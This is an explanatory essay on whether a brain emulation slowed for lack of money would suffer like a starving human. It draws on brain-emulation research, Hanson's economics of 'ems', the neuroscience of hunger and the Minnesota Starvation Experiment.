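# Would a Slowed Brain Emulation Suffer as a Starving Human Does?

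## Brain emulations, clock speed and three senses of deprivation

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. An emulated person would need no food, but would need hardware, electricity and storage, which someone would have to pay for.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in detail what an economy full of brain emulations, which he calls "ems", might look like. Most of his ems earn about a subsistence wage, just enough to cover the cost of running and storing them. If an em earned less than that, whoever controls the hardware could run it more slowly, stop it, or delete it, but it would not waste away. Whether any of this would be like starving depends partly on how an emulation works and partly on which of several kinds of deprivation one means.

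### What an emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, whereas an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

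The distinction matters for suffering because a program that only imitates the talk of hungry people could print complaints with no hunger-like process behind them. An emulation's complaints would come from a process that matches the one in a hungry brain, though this doesn't settle whether anyone feels it.

To build a brain emulation, researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Modellers give each neuron and synapse an equation and fit the equations to the earlier recordings. Finally, they connect the model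 to a simulated or robotic body, which turns the model's output into speech and movement and sends sensation back. This loop can also carry hormones and other chemical signals. Human hunger relies on such signals, so whether an emulation could feel hungry would depend partly on which signals its builders included.

### How far brain simulation has come

Among animals with reasonably complex behaviour, brain emulation has got furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model the same year. Each model neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it, fires on reaching a threshold and resets. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука,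 the model's pattern of connections and number of contacts came from measurement. Machine learning predicted the chemical type of each synapse, and every neuron got the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure those cell by cell. Even so, the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Shiu.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The brain model was based on Shiu's published work. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the new part, which linked the model to the body. More virtual flies followed in September, some of which played video games. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the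 source code and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

Researchers have mapped very little of the human brain at the level of synapses. The largest piece they have imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked 104 of them. Images of a whole human brain at this resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

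Computers can already simulate as many neurons and synapses as a human brain has. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the density of connections between regions, but drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random, so the model doesn't copy any particular person's brain. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. The software can discard synapses and regenerate them from a random seed when needed, which is possible only because they hold nobody's memories.

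Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, thinks in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that it will probably take a few decades before anyone runs a human brain in software. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The two estimates are hardly independent, because the institute's Anton Arkhipov wrote the report with Schons, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by the report's guess.

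### Clock speed and the two kinds of time

Large, detailed brain simulations have often run slower than real time. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. It took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Arkhipov, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that this was fast for its kind and that detailed simulations thousands of times slower than real time are not uncommon. He also said that the model lacks several features, including the ability to rewire its connections, and warned that running a brain model does not make it complete or accurate. According to figures in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a detailed model of one region of rat cortex takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity, about 864 times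 slower than real time. The human-sized but much simpler model in *Digital Twin Brain* took between 65 and 118.8 seconds to simulate one second, depending on the rhythm of its activity.

These ratios compare two kinds of time. Wall-clock time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it. An emulation's clock speed is how fast it runs compared with a biological brain, and the usual assumption links the three in a simple way:

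subjective time = wall-clock time × clock speed

A day has 86,400 seconds, so an em running at 1/1000 of human speed goes through about 86 seconds of subjective time per day. Hanson calls this a milli-em, and he calls an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human a kilo-em.

| Clock speed | One day outside | One year outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2.7 years | 1000 years |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year |
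| 1/32 | 45 minutes | 11 days |
| 1/1000 | 86 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.09 seconds | 32 seconds |

Engineers often quote the inverse of clock speed. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) defines the "real-time factor" as wall-clock time divided by biological time, so the mouse cortex has a real-time factor of 32 and a clock speed of 1/32. At that speed it simulates 45 minutes of biological time a day, though nothing suggests that anyone experiences them. The mouse model was slow because the hardware could go no faster, whereas a poor em would be slow because speed costs money. Hanson takes the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

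### Slowing, pausing and erasing

Slowing an emulation means running it at a lower clock speed. It keeps thinking, but more time passes in the outside world between one of its moments and the next. Pausing sets the clock speed to zero and keeps the data. Nothing happens in the emulation until someone resumes it, and the only remaining expense is the storage cost of its data. Erasure deletes the data, so the emulation can't be resumed.

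In practice, backups would blur the line between pausing and erasure. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An em with a recent archive would lose at most those few minutes if its running version disappeared, but it would lose everything if the archive disappeared too. A pause lasts only as long as someone pays for storage. If the payments stop, the paused em can be erased without noticing.

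Human life has no real counterpart to slowing by a factor of a thousand. General anaesthesia is the nearest thing to a pause, but an anaesthetised body still uses up its energy reserves, so a person kept unconscious through a famine would still starve. An emulation could stay in storage through a decade of scarcity and resume in the same condition.

### Minds and moral status

If emulations had no experiences, none of this could resemble starvation. The main reason to think they might is functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how states cause one another, not on what they are made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to produce and that in turn produces wincing, worry and efforts to get away. Neurons can fill that causal role, and in principle so can circuits. Functionalism suits emulations particularly well because an emulation, by definition, copies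 a brain's causal dynamics. But it copies them only at the chosen level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as unsettled which biological details a faithful copy needs. Their report does not address consciousness. The rest of the argument relies on functionalism, which is tested later against the case of a mind that runs extremely slowly.

If an emulation is conscious, how others treat it may matter morally. Padraic Gidney's *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations* uses "moral status" to mean being a source of claims on moral agents, and in particular giving them a reason not to interfere with you. Everyone has this reason, so a stranger has as much reason not to interfere with a child as the child's parent does. Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity for consciousness, which a conscious emulation would have. Others tie it to autonomy or membership of a social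 community, which an emulation with a human character could plausibly have too. Theories that would exclude a conscious emulation are less common, such as the view in environmental ethics that moral standing belongs to things that nature produced and nobody made.

Gidney thinks emulations are much more likely to be conscious than other AI systems, since their behaviour and neural blueprint would be nearly identical to ours. He also argues that no one could ever establish that they are conscious, and so calls them "moral question marks". Peter Carruthers, whom Gidney opposes, holds that moral concern does not depend on consciousness. Carruthers imagines a man named Phenumb who pursues projects as other people do but feels nothing when they succeed or fail, and he still finds it appropriate to sympathise with Phenumb when they fail. Readers who share that reaction already accept that a loss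 can matter even when the person who suffers it feels nothing.

### Three senses of deprivation

Felt deprivation is an unpleasant experience, such as hunger, that comes from lacking something. Comparative harm is being worse off than one would otherwise have been, whether or not one feels it. Relative deprivation is having less than the people one lives among, and losing standing and contact as a result.

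Each kind of deprivation can occur without the others. A healthy man who fasts for a day with his congregation feels hungry, but he may be no worse off for it and has not fallen behind anybody. A patient whose illness has taken away her appetite can lose a dangerous amount of weight without wanting to eat. A family with a secure and sufficient income, whose neighbours are all rich, may eat well but be unable to join in what the neighbours do.

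Starvation normally involves all three senses of deprivation at once. A farm labourer whose wages no longer buy enough bread is hungry, and the hunger is awful. He is also losing strength, and perhaps decades of life, that he would have kept on a full diet, and this would be true even in hours when he felt nothing. Meanwhile the landowners still eat, while he has sold his good coat, cannot invite people back for a meal, and has stopped going to weddings. People who see him don't need to ask which part of this makes his situation terrible, because any relief would have to include food.

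An emulation could be deprived in one of these senses without being deprived in the others, as Hanson's forecast illustrates. His ems are poor, yet they "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime, or unexpected death". Retirement at a very slow speed costs them little, but a slow retiree can expect fewer subjective years of life, because the surrounding civilisation may collapse before it has experienced many. Speed also marks status among ems, and speeds cluster into something like social classes. All this is economic reasoning about minds that do not exist, and the claim that ems need not suffer hunger is weaker than a claim that they would not.

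We therefore have to compare the em with the starving labourer one kind of deprivation at a time. Does an em feel pain when it cannot pay for its computing and slows to a thousandth of its former speed? If not, has it still lost something, in running time or the company of others, that should trouble us as much as the labourer's hunger?

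## Why an emulation short of money would be slowed

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't much mind whether there are more of her. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy's hardware. The copy will know all the contract law she knows and can start work at once. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living, and she has reason to agree again as long as lawyers earn more than that. Each copy adds to the competition, until the wage falls to nearly the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

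Most people might refuse to be copied on these terms, but copies of the few who agree can fill the whole market. Copying stops when no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or when ems can no longer earn enough to live on. Hanson expects wages to end up near the second limit. Copies inherit the attitudes of whoever agreed to be copied, and lenders prefer capable people who will work for little.

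Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Modern human populations have escaped this because people take decades to raise and train, and economies have grown faster than families. Factories could turn out em hardware much more quickly. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that the wage for each job must then fall to the sum of three things:

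wage = cost of running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever it takes to get a second productive em to compete

If a million copies share one education, each copy's share of the training cost is close to zero. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once there were 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. An em earning four times that cost would have some money to spare, though not much by the standards of a rich country today.

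He assumes competitive markets, little regulation, enough ems willing to copy themselves, and no agreement among them to keep wages up. A government could set a minimum wage, but he thinks employers would evade it with hidden copies or work would move elsewhere. He accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) criticizes much of the book, including its forecast of an economy that doubles every month. Yet in another Econlib post he accepts that the Malthusian model, which has failed for biological humans for centuries, would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

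### Whether wages would have to fall

The main economic objection is that more workers need not mean lower wages. Philip Trammell asks what happens to human wages once machines can do everything people do. Suppose that doubling all workers and equipment doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Adding robots that can replace workers is then like adding people. If investors build other equipment in proportion, each worker has as much to work with as before, and wages need not change.

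In Trammell's simplest case with perfect substitution, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. One more worker adds B, however many robots there are. If land or some other fixed resource limits production, output may instead be Y = √(AK + BL). One more worker then adds B ÷ (2√(AK + BL)), which shrinks as robots accumulate. So robots reliably lower wages only if returns are decreasing and machines are close substitutes for people. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because natural resources receive a small share of income. He also says wages could fall if investors moved capital out of equipment for workers and into production that needs no workers.

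Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects fixed resources to eventually push wages down despite innovation. Innovation may keep wages up for many years, but it can't continue forever, because productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

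Trammell's objection helps biological workers more than ems. In his robot example, the equations imply that a human's wage equals the rent on the capital in one robot that can do a human's work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gets a similar result from a more general model. As computing becomes abundant, wages approach the value of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills, and labour's share of income approaches zero, but average human wages still end up higher than before. A human who needs food and a house might live well on such a wage. Unless it owned its hardware, an em would have to spend most of that wage renting the computing that does the work, so it could be poor even if human wages never fell.

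An emulation could also earn less than it costs to run. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, and Hanson told Gizmodo that they might need two to four centuries to get there. That forecast now looks too slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If an AI could draft a contract with a tenth of the computing an emulated lawyer needs, no employer would pay the lawyer enough to cover her computing bill. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that physical tasks may need so much computing that humans keep them for a long time, but this would not help an emulation much if it had to buy the same computing.

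### What speed costs

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the economics of slowing with two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing, but both need the same amount of memory to hold the contents of a brain. The yearly cost of an em is therefore roughly

C(s) = M + P·s

where M is the yearly storage cost, P is the yearly cost of running at human speed, and s is the clock speed.

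Suppose an em's income just covers the yearly cost of its storage, M, and of running at human speed, P. If that income falls by 90 percent, the em can afford to run at 0.1 − 0.9 × M/P of human speed, which is almost exactly a tenth because storage is so cheap compared with running. If it can rent hardware by the day, it could instead run at human speed for about 36 days a year and stay paused for the rest, for about the same price.

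Slowing saves less and less as the speed approaches M/P, where half the bill is already for storage.

| Clock speed | Yearly cost | Saved by halving the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × M/P | 101M | 49.5% |
| 10 × M/P | 11M | 45% |
| M/P | 2M | 25% |
| 0.1 × M/P | 1.1M | 4.5% |
| 0 (paused) | M | – |

An em with an income of exactly M can stay paused indefinitely. It has to be erased only if its income is below M, and savings or a benefactor can delay erasure.

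The formula assumes that income doesn't depend on speed, which is true of an em living on investments or charity. But an em living on wages earns half as much when it thinks half as fast, because it does half as much work. If each hour of its work earns less than the hour costs to run, slowing down reduces its losses but never produces a surplus to pay for storage. The em then needs some other income to survive.

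For example, suppose that an em's wages cover 90 percent of its running cost at any speed, and that its investment income, after paying for storage, covers 1 percent of the cost of running at human speed. Without working, it could run at 1/100 of human speed. If it works, its investments need to cover only the remaining tenth of its running cost, so it can run at 1/10 of human speed. Without the investments, it could not even stay paused, because it could not pay for storage. Slowing is therefore mainly a way to make savings or other people's help last longer.

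### The slowest speed worth paying for

While finishing his book in 2015, Hanson needed to estimate M/P to work out how slow the slowest ems would be. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts supplied the figures. Its *Cost of human-level information storage* assumes that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 at the prices it used. If the disks are replaced every five years, that is $60 to $600 a year.

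Computing was far more expensive than storage. One estimate used TEPS, a benchmark of how fast a computer can move information around, to put the cost of matching a brain at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, or about $41 million to $1.5 billion for a year at human speed. On these figures, M/P lies between about one twenty-millionth and one seventy-thousandth, so the em could lose almost all its money and still afford to be stored.

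Other estimates, based on how many calculations a brain performs, ran from $3 to $1 trillion an hour. Using AI Impacts' numbers, Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between one hundred-trillionth and one millionth of human speed, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. He wrote in *The Ghosts Of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the ratio had apparently changed little in four decades, so he hoped it would hold for future hardware.

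The range is uncertain, even though it covers eight orders of magnitude. Its middle value is about 400 times lower than the lowest ratio from the TEPS estimate. At the other extreme, if computing a brain cost $3 an hour, storage would cost between 1/430 and 1/43 as much as running the em, far above Hanson's upper limit. An em that lost 99 percent of its income might then be unable to pay even for storage. How far a poor em could slow down therefore depends heavily on how much computing a brain needs, which nobody knows.

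Grace illustrates these speeds with someone who has been running since the beginning of the universe. By her reckoning, this person would have experienced about an hour at the slowest speed, a year at the middle one and a thousand years at the fastest. The first two figures are about right for a universe about 13.8 billion years old, but the fastest speed, a millionth, would give nearly 14,000 years. Grace adds that such an em would in effect skip the em economy and arrive in whatever followed. If that economy lasted a thousand years, an em at the middle speed would experience about three seconds of it.

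### Slow retirement

Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. An em that can no longer support itself by working could then retire on its investments and run slowly. If it has saved enough to run for one year at human speed, and earns 5 percent a year after inflation, it can run at about 1/20 of human speed without spending its capital. At a millionth of human speed, a calendar year of retirement would cost about as much as 32 seconds at human speed, plus the cost of storage.

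Employers could also retire short-lived copies to slow leisure instead of ending them. Hanson predicts that most em workers would be short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", because an em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy that ends after eight hours of work. He told Gizmodo that the main obstacles to retiring indefinitely would be low interest rates and upheavals such as wars and revolutions.

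He compares slow retirees to ghosts because they have less money and influence than working ems, respond slowly, and might be visible to working ems only in special views. He pictures an underworld of slower and slower ems beneath each em, so that one whose career and investments fail has "a very long hill to slide down" before erasure. He expects a typical em to run at a thousand times human speed. On his middle estimate, it could lose nine-tenths of its income about thirteen times in a row before further slowing stopped being worthwhile.

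### A recession compared with a famine

Some commentators have compared a recession among ems to a failed harvest among subsistence farmers. Wages would be close to running costs and ems would have few luxuries to cut, so a modest fall in wages could leave enormous numbers of them unable to pay. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson calls the em era "a subsistence economy", in which most production goes into computers, energy, cooling and whatever else ems need to keep running.

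How well the comparison fits depends on the cause of the recession. A failed harvest leaves less food and raises its price. If customers stopped buying what ems produce, the computers would still be there, and owners would have to lower the rent to keep them in use. Hanson expects ems on efficient hardware to spend about as much on rent as on energy and cooling, so even free hardware would only halve the running cost. Still, cheaper rent might be enough for an em whose wage fell by a third. A long electricity shortage would be more like a failed harvest, because there would be less running time available and each hour would cost more.

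If orders fell, employers would probably start by making fewer spurs, the ems that last only hours and do most of the labor in Hanson's forecast. This is closer to a fall in births than to a famine, since nobody would have to stop an em that expected to continue.

Ems with savings would slow down, as would retirees whose investments paid less. An em without savings might get help from its clan, the group of all copies of one original human, which Hanson expects to pool finances as families do. Employers and lenders would have good reason to pause skilled workers they expected to need again, since storing them would cost much less than training replacements.

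That leaves the ems whose storage nobody wants to pay for. They might be recent copies that differ little from others still running, or copies made with borrowed money for a venture that failed. Hanson wrote in 1994 that such a copy would have to be "evicted" from its hardware, and that ems would evolve to mind eviction not much more than forgetting a drunken party. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts that they would accept eviction without resisting, since each copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity.

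A severe famine can leave too little food to keep everyone alive, however people share it. Ems would be much less likely to face such a shortage. Even using the highest of the TEPS ratios, storing every em that had been running at human speed would cost less than 0.002 percent of what running them had cost. Total income could fall by 99.99 percent and still pay for all their storage, as long as they had not filled the archives with old copies. Ems erased in a recession would almost always be erased because nobody with money chose to store them.

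In a purely human economy, Barnett writes, workers starve to death when pay falls below subsistence, and the shortage of labour pushes pay back up. Pausing ems would also reduce the supply of labour, but the paused workers could return when wages recovered.

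## How starvation makes a human being suffer

A healthy person who stops eating has enough fat to live on for weeks, but hunger begins within hours. Hunger depends on hormones that change as the stomach empties and energy reserves shrink, and on brain cells that respond to those hormones.

### From missing food to hunger

Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, so leptin falls as a person loses fat. Insulin falls too. Meanwhile, the stomach releases ghrelin, the only known circulating hormone that stimulates appetite, according to *Diverging metabolic programmes and behaviours during states of starvation*.

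These hormones act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. It contains a small group of cells called AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related peptide, which they release. Leptin and insulin normally inhibit these neurons, as the review *Obesity* explains. During a fast this inhibition weakens and ghrelin stimulates the neurons, so they become increasingly active. They inhibit other neurons that produce a feeling of fullness, and the animal looks for food.

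AgRP neurons respond to cues about food as well as to the body's energy reserves. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, they fall quiet within seconds, often before it has taken a bite, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, found that the neurons quickly became active when mice had reason to expect a fast. If people work the same way, someone who expects to go without food may feel hungrier than someone who has eaten just as little but expects dinner.

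### Whether the hunger signal is unpleasant

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is), Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) tested whether the signal from AgRP neurons feels bad, since a signal could make an animal eat without being unpleasant. Mice learned to avoid places and flavours paired with artificial activation of these neurons, and came to prefer those paired with switching the neurons off. Activating neurons that produce thirst also taught mice avoidance. Betley and colleagues concluded that hunger works partly through learning, because finding food reduces an unpleasant signal and the mouse learns to go back to whatever it saw or tasted at the time.

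A year later Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) challenged this account in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. They bred mice whose AgRP neurons fire in response to laser light, and let them eat as much as they wanted. Then they stimulated the neurons for an hour with no food present, turned off the laser and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised what they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. When the mice had to wait half an hour for food after an effective dose of stimulation, they ate only modestly less. They also came to prefer a flavour they had liked less if they regularly tasted it after stimulation.

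Chen and colleagues then gave mice control of the laser. Mice that had learned to use the lever with food nearby pressed it to turn on their own hunger neurons, but those that had learned without food hardly pressed it. In a separate test, where each press stopped the stimulation for 20 seconds, mice did not work to turn the neurons off.

Betley and colleagues had also found this last result, which fits poorly with their view because one would expect a distressed animal to work for relief. But if the effect of the neurons outlasts their activity by tens of minutes, a 20-second pause may not have brought any relief. The two groups also studied different periods. Betley and colleagues looked at ongoing activity without food, while Chen and colleagues looked at what remains once food has arrived. Chen and colleagues accept that there may be an unpleasant signal before food arrives.

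Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They stimulated AgRP neurons in mice while measuring dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and reward. Stimulation alone did not raise the average dopamine level, but the mice released much more dopamine than usual when food appeared, and less than usual in response to cocaine. They interpret hunger as "intrinsically unpleasant" but also as making eating more rewarding. But their own experiments measured dopamine and eating, so the evidence that hunger is unpleasant still comes mainly from the places and flavours that Betley's mice avoided.

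In *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, researchers tracked healthy adults' blood glucose while the participants reported their mood and hunger in daily life. Lower glucose went with worse mood, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for reported hunger. This suggests that low glucose worsens mood largely because people notice they are hungry. The study can't prove this because the researchers didn't assign anyone to go hungry, and the participants were between meals rather than starving. The association was also stronger for good moods than for bad ones, so hungry participants may partly have been missing the pleasure of having eaten.

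### The Minnesota Starvation Experiment

In November 1944 the physiologist Ancel Keys began an experiment at the University of Minnesota to find out how to treat civilians starved by the war. *They starved so that others be better fed* (Kalm and Semba, 2005) describes the 36 participants, all conscientious objectors. They were young and physically fit, and weighed about 69 kilograms on average.

For the first 12 weeks the men ate normally, reaching about 3,500 kilocalories a day, according to *Modeling transitions in body composition*. Keys then cut this roughly in half, to between 1,600 and 1,800 kilocalories, for 24 weeks. By the end of that period the men had lost about a quarter of their weight, or some 17 kilograms each. A 20-week recovery period followed.

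*Tailoring nutrition therapy to illness and recovery* reports that their strength fell by 21 percent, measured by how hard they could pull upwards on a machine. Their limbs swelled with fluid, and they all complained of feeling old and constantly tired. Many became anaemic, and some lost hair or slept badly. They grew depressed and anxious, lost interest in sex and became obsessed with food. So many were tempted to cheat on the diet that Keys stopped letting anyone go out alone.

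The men also became restless and irritable and had trouble controlling their impulses. According to *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, some went on spending sprees or reported violent urges. It is less clear that they lost any ability to think. SciBabe's *Daily MOS*, a blog post, reports that they felt mentally foggy although their cognition looked normal in tests. They may have reasoned as well as before when given a problem, but spent the rest of the day thinking about food.

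One of the men, 24-year-old Franklin Watkins, had vivid dreams of eating an old man's flesh. When Keys confronted him about secretly drinking milkshakes in town, Watkins broke down in tears, then threatened to kill Keys and himself. Keys sent him to a psychiatric ward, where his mood and thinking returned to normal after a few days of ordinary meals. He can't have regained much muscle in that time, so his breakdown probably depended more on his lack of food at the time than on lasting damage to his body. Being released from the experiment may also have helped him recover.

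Starvation in wartime could be far worse than in the Minnesota experiment. Some prisoners lived for years on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less, according to *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*. The Minnesota volunteers had doctors around them and knew when they would eat again. In a famine, people also have to watch their children go hungry, accidents become more common and social order breaks down. The Minnesota men were miserable even without most of these hardships, so starvation can be awful without the fear of death.

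### Starving without hunger

Thirteen-lined ground squirrels go without food for five to seven months every winter. They spend most of this time in torpor, with a body temperature of 2 to 4 °C, but every two or three weeks they warm up and stay active for about a day. *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation* (Mohr, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2024) reports that squirrels offered food on these days ate 2.4 grams a day, compared with 14 grams in summer. By the end of the season the hibernating squirrels had lost about half their starting weight, twice the proportion the Minnesota men lost.

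Hibernating squirrels had plenty of the hormone ghrelin in their blood, but their brains hardly responded to it. In summer, an injection of ghrelin raised the amount a squirrel ate in two hours from 0.3 to 2.3 grams. During hibernation, an injection made little difference, although the neurons still had working receptors for the hormone.

The researchers traced at least part of this to a thyroid hormone, T3, which makes AgRP neurons easier to excite. The hibernating squirrels had normal amounts of T3 in their blood but less than half the summer amount in the hypothalamus. When Mohr and colleagues infused T3 into the hypothalamus one winter, the squirrels ate 2.5 grams over the next day instead of 1.6. In another winter, with a much smaller dose, they ate 3.3 grams instead of 1.6. These tests used only five and four animals, respectively. The treated squirrels still ate far less than in summer,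 so T3 is probably not the whole explanation.

A squirrel that is awake, has lost a third or a half of its weight and mostly ignores a bowl of food is probably not suffering much from hunger, though we can only judge by its behaviour. The squirrels had also fattened themselves for hibernation, whereas starving people lose a great deal of muscle. In an earlier American experiment in the winter of 1917–18, twelve students lost about 12 percent of their weight on a restricted diet, and *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function* gives an estimate that muscle made up half of the greatest loss. Not all hibernators lose their appetite, however. Species that store food wake up and eat it, and young garden dormice eat more as spring approaches, according to *Huddling and food availability shape seasonal torpor and energetics*.

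Hunger would harm a squirrel with no food in its burrow, because it might send the animal outside to be eaten. In other animals, losing hunger can be fatal. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice can stop eating and starve to death when researchers destroy their AgRP neurons. Destroying the same neurons in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. The effect in adults depends on the method, and some experiments have found a smaller one.

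People can also need food badly without wanting it, as when a severe infection suppresses their appetite. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* links anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people severely restrict their food, to a failure to recognise hunger. Yet people with anorexia nervosa are often depressed and preoccupied with food, as the Minnesota men were. *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* quotes a view from the eating-disorder literature that many symptoms doctors once attributed to the disorder are symptoms of starvation. If that is right, starvation can make people miserable even when they don't recognise that they are hungry.

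The mice in the laser experiments, by contrast, had eaten as much as they liked and did not lack energy, but artificially activating a few of their brain cells for an hour made them eat as if they had fasted all night.

### What an emulation would have to lack or share

A lack of energy hurts an animal only through signals that evolved to make it eat and through damage to its body, including its brain. A brain with no energy at all would feel nothing. For an emulation's poverty to be like starvation, the emulation would need to go through something similar. Whether it would have any such signals is a separate question.

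| What a starving person faces | Where it comes from | Sense of deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Hormones and the neurons that respond to them | Felt |
| Weakness | Wasted muscle, anaemia, too little fuel | Felt and comparative |
| Impaired thought | Obsession with food, apathy, poor self-control | Felt and comparative |
| Fear | Knowing that food may not come | Felt |
| Isolation | Irritability and withdrawal, no money or strength for company | Felt and relative |
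| Early death | Exhausted reserves and failing organs | Comparative |

Some of these effects make others worse. A man who is always tired and thinking about bread is poor company, so his friends may stop visiting when he needs them to bring food. Fear may sharpen hunger, if the neurons that respond to an expected fast in mice respond the same way in humans.

Removing one of these harms may not relieve the others. A drug that took away the feeling of hunger would spare a starving man a great deal of pain, but he would still grow weaker, and he might die sooner if he stopped looking for food.

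## What slowing changes inside an emulation

Starvation changes how one state of a brain leads to the next, whereas slowing an emulation only makes the computer take longer to calculate the next state. If the emulation's surroundings slow down with it, it can't tell that it has been slowed.

### Why slowing alone goes unnoticed

A computer runs an emulation in steps. At each step the program holds a very long list of numbers, including the voltage of every neuron, the strength of every synapse and the level of any hormone its builders included. This list is the emulation's state, x. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe such a system with two equations, which amount to

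x(t+1) = f(x(t), I(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f takes the current state and any input, I, and gives the next state. The rule g turns the state into output, O, such as speech.

Here t counts steps. If each step stands for a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, 10,000 steps make one second of subjective time, however long the computer takes to run them. Engineers also distinguish simulated time from computing time, and *Constructive community race* (2025) calls simulated time "model time". A computer that needs a tenth of a second for each step has a clock speed of 1/1000, but f does not include that number.

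Suppose two runs of one emulation, one fast and one slow, start from the same state and get the same input at every step. Because f is the same, both runs reach the same state after the first step, and so after every later step. At each step they have the same memories and say the same words. The slow emulation therefore can't notice that it is slow, because it would have to think or remember something that the fast one didn't, and then their states would differ.

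The argument holds only if f and the inputs stay the same, but it allows for randomness. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that noise or chaos can make an emulation behave differently from the original or from another emulation. If two runs at different speeds take their random numbers from the same stored list, they still match exactly. With fresh random numbers they would diverge, but so would two runs at the same speed, so an emulation couldn't use the divergence to tell how fast it was running.

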